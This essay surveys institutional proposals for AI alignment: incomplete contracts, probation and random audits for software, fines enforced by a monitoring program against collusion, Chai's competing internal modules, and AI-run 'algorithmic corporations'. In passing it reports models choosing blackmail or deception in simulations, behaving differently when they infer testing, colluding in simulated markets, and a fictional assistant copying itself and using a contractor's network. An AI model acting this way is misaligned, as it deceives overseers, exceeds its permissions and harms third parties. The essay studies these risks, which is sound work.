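The online post *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* suggests that a scheme for keeping the parts of an AI system working towards one goal should also work on a company's employees, unless there is a clear reason why it wouldn't. For example, it should be able to deal with an employee who destroys documentation to make himself irreplaceable. One reader replied that people and software fail differently. It is hard to get honest sums from people who care about the result, but a processor never gets bored or falsifies a sum. The reader also pointed out that many methods for controlling AI, such as copying a system or monitoring its thoughts, can't be used on employees. The comparison is still useful when applying methods from companies to AI, because a method that works on employees may depend on something that software lacks.

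Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare designing AI to drafting contracts. No contract covers everything, because nobody can foresee every situation. Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and there is a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker's contract doesn't cover vases either, but she walks round the vase because she knows how her employer, her colleagues and if necessary a court would regard breaking it. Law and custom fill the gaps in her contract. They conclude that AI systems need to learn to predict such judgements, including judgements about actions nobody has listed.

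They proposed this in 2018 as a research direction and did not test it. It assumes that a system that can predict disapproval will also avoid it. Language models have since become good at the prediction, but they don't always act on it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) points to simulations in which leading models chose blackmail or deception because it served their goal, while acknowledging that they were breaking the rules. The worker also knows that people would disapprove if she broke the vase, but she has a job to lose and may not want to break other people's things. A model that only predicts disapproval has neither of these reasons to avoid it.

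### Software on probation

Danzig would manage software like a junior official if it changes over time and meets situations nobody can fully predict. Managers train and certify officials, then keep them on probation, supervise and audit them, and either give them wider responsibilities or remove them. Danzig thinks the usual engineering approach of testing a machine, approving it and then putting it to work is wrong for such software.

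In a benefits office, an AI system might begin by drafting letters for an official to check. After some months of clean audits, it could decide small claims, and later larger ones. If audits found a pattern of wrong refusals, it would go back to drafting letters. Such audits would have stopped Robodebt's income averaging early if someone had acted on their findings.

Danzig presented this as a lesson from the history of bureaucracy and did not test it on AI systems. The lesson assumes that a system which behaves well in small matters will behave well in large ones. Employers expect the same of people, but there is less reason to expect it of software. Pierucci and colleagues cite research showing that models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. A junior official also behaves better during probation, but she usually can't tell which of her files an auditor will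 check. Auditing a random selection of real cases would help with software too, because the software usually couldn't tell which cases would be checked.

Updates are another difficulty, because a developer may replace a model within months, while an official who earns a promotion is still the same person the next year. The office would have to put the new model on probation even if its predecessor had a spotless record. But the office could learn about thousands of identical copies by watching a few of them.

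### Fines for software

Pierucci and colleagues think human institutions work partly because people have moral commitments, emotions and reputations to protect. AI systems may have no reliable equivalent, so their proposal relies on penalties alone, which can be applied without knowing what an agent wants. A public document sets out the standing an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations in the agents' recorded actions and messages, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalty. An agent can also earn back its good standing.

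The theory requires the penalty to exceed the most an agent could gain by breaking the rule. If fixing a price would earn an agent 10 and the fine is 12, the agent loses 2 overall. But this assumes that the Oracle catches every violation. If it catches only half, the fine has to be more than 20 for the average penalty to exceed 10.

The calculation also covers only an agent that breaks the rule alone, although the proposal is meant to prevent collusion. If three agents could gain 60 by acting together, each would get 20, and a fine of 12 would not deter any of them. The penalty would have to exceed what each agent could gain from any group it might join, which is much harder to estimate.

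Pierucci and colleagues claim that their scheme saves a lot of work. The July attack on Hugging Face involved roughly 1,200 agents. Checking how every pair among that many agents might behave together would mean examining 719,400 pairs. Under the scheme, the designers check one set of rules and then monitor each agent. This is an advantage as long as the rules stay adequate, but the designers will have to estimate the penalties again if the agents become more capable or find new ways to profit together.

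Unlike most such proposals, this one has been tested. In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of two rival firms in a simulated market. In each round the firms chose how much of several products to make, and prices fell as output rose. Earlier experiments had found that models tend to divide such a market between them, each specialising in different products and so avoiding competition.

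When there was no rule against collusion, half of 90 runs showed severe collusion. With the penalties in force, only 5 of 90 did. A written instruction not to collude, with no penalty attached, made no reliable difference. The experiment used six pairings of models, including pairs from different developers, so the result does not depend on a single model.

This is good evidence that enforcement can work where instructions fail, at least in a simple market. But the models were set up to seek profit, which fines directly reduce, so fines might not deter an agent with a different aim. The same team also designed and tested the scheme, and both the penalties and the main measures of success relied on market results. Some firms may therefore have learned to appear more competitive than they were, as some English ambulance services did with their punctuality.

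Exact rules also encourage agents to go right up to the limit. *Learning from Learning Machines* instead recommends broad principles that people interpret, because the number of exact rules needed to capture a complicated human judgement may grow exponentially. For example, a law could forbid firms to restrict competition and leave judges to decide whether a new arrangement does so. Firms would then find it harder to work out exactly how much they could get away with. But judges are slow, and an automated market could do a lot of damage before the first hearing. The two approaches could work together, with automatic penalties for clear violations and people deciding the doubtful cases.

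### A market inside the machine

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes building an institution into the AI system itself. Chai compares correcting a model's bad answers one by one to keeping order with police in a city that has no property law. Property and contracts make honest trade a better option than theft, so most people behave well even when no officer is watching.

In Chai's design, five modules compete for computing power. They handle exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. If the exploration module produces a plausible but false answer, the knowledge module detects that the answer conflicts with stored facts, and the modules responsible get less computing power in later rounds. Over time, modules should keep the most computing power by giving honest answers. People would choose the modules, set how strongly each one restrains the others, and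 watch for trouble. If the rules module's share fell close to zero, for example, they would know that the system was losing its restraint.

The design assumes an AI system with separate modules whose contributions are measurable. Widely used language models do not have such modules with their own budgets. Chai's paper reports no experiment and builds on four of Chai's own manuscripts that were still awaiting publication.

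Chai acknowledges some of the weaknesses. The modules might converge on bland, low-risk answers that help nobody, and the design can't determine which values a system ought to serve. It also depends on a rule that gives each module computing power in proportion to its true contribution. True contribution is hard to measure, as it was for the bicycle shop owner, who could count only his mechanic's repairs. If the knowledge module has a fact wrong, the system will penalize the module that answered correctly.

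Chai's broader aim doesn't depend on the five modules. Chai argues that because no institution is perfect, designers should worry less about getting the design right at the start and more about whether people can see the institution going wrong and change it. By that standard, the founders who made parking permits perpetual failed, even if every detail of their scheme was sensible at the time.

### Companies run by AI

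A penalty has to fall on whoever broke the rule, which is difficult when the rule-breaker is an AI that can copy itself, merge with others or disappear. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention this as an open problem in adapting anti-cartel law to AI. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates it with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection.

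Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could own property and make contracts, and people it harmed could sue it. Every official action would need the corporation's digital certificate, so a court could trace it to the human owners. The AI managers could give other agents limited permission to act, much as a company lets a junior buyer spend up to a fixed amount.

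The corporation would also hold the money and computing power that its managers need to pursue their goals. Paying damages would reduce both, so managers would have a reason to obey the law and choose carefully which agents to trust. Corporations that gave power to the wrong agents would tend to waste their resources and close. As with Pierucci and colleagues' fines, this is supposed to work whether or not an AI system has anything like a conscience.

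The proposal assumes that the agents have goals that last long enough for a loss to matter, and that they can't get computing power any other way. A lawsuit would do little to deter an agent that had stolen its supply. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. They make a legal argument, and nobody has tested such a corporation. Experience with ordinary companies offers some support, since the cigarette makers changed once lawsuits became expensive enough, but it also shows that such change can take a long time.

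Damages have an upper limit, too, because a corporation can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a corporation with $1 million has a plan with a 90 per cent chance of earning $2 million and a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm to the public is $100 million. But the corporation's expected profit is $1.7 million (0.9 × $2 million − 0.1 × $1 million), so it goes ahead. Lawmakers could require it to carry insurance, as they do with drivers, which would give an insurer a reason to inspect it. They could also make the human owners pay whatever the corporation could not, which would give the owners a strong reason to find out what their managers were doing.

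Neither remedy would help if these corporations became so rich that damages no longer deterred them. Arbel and colleagues expect the ones that look after their resources best to survive competition. Those survivors could obey every court order and still come to resemble the automated companies in Critch's story, which people could no longer shut down without doing themselves too much harm.
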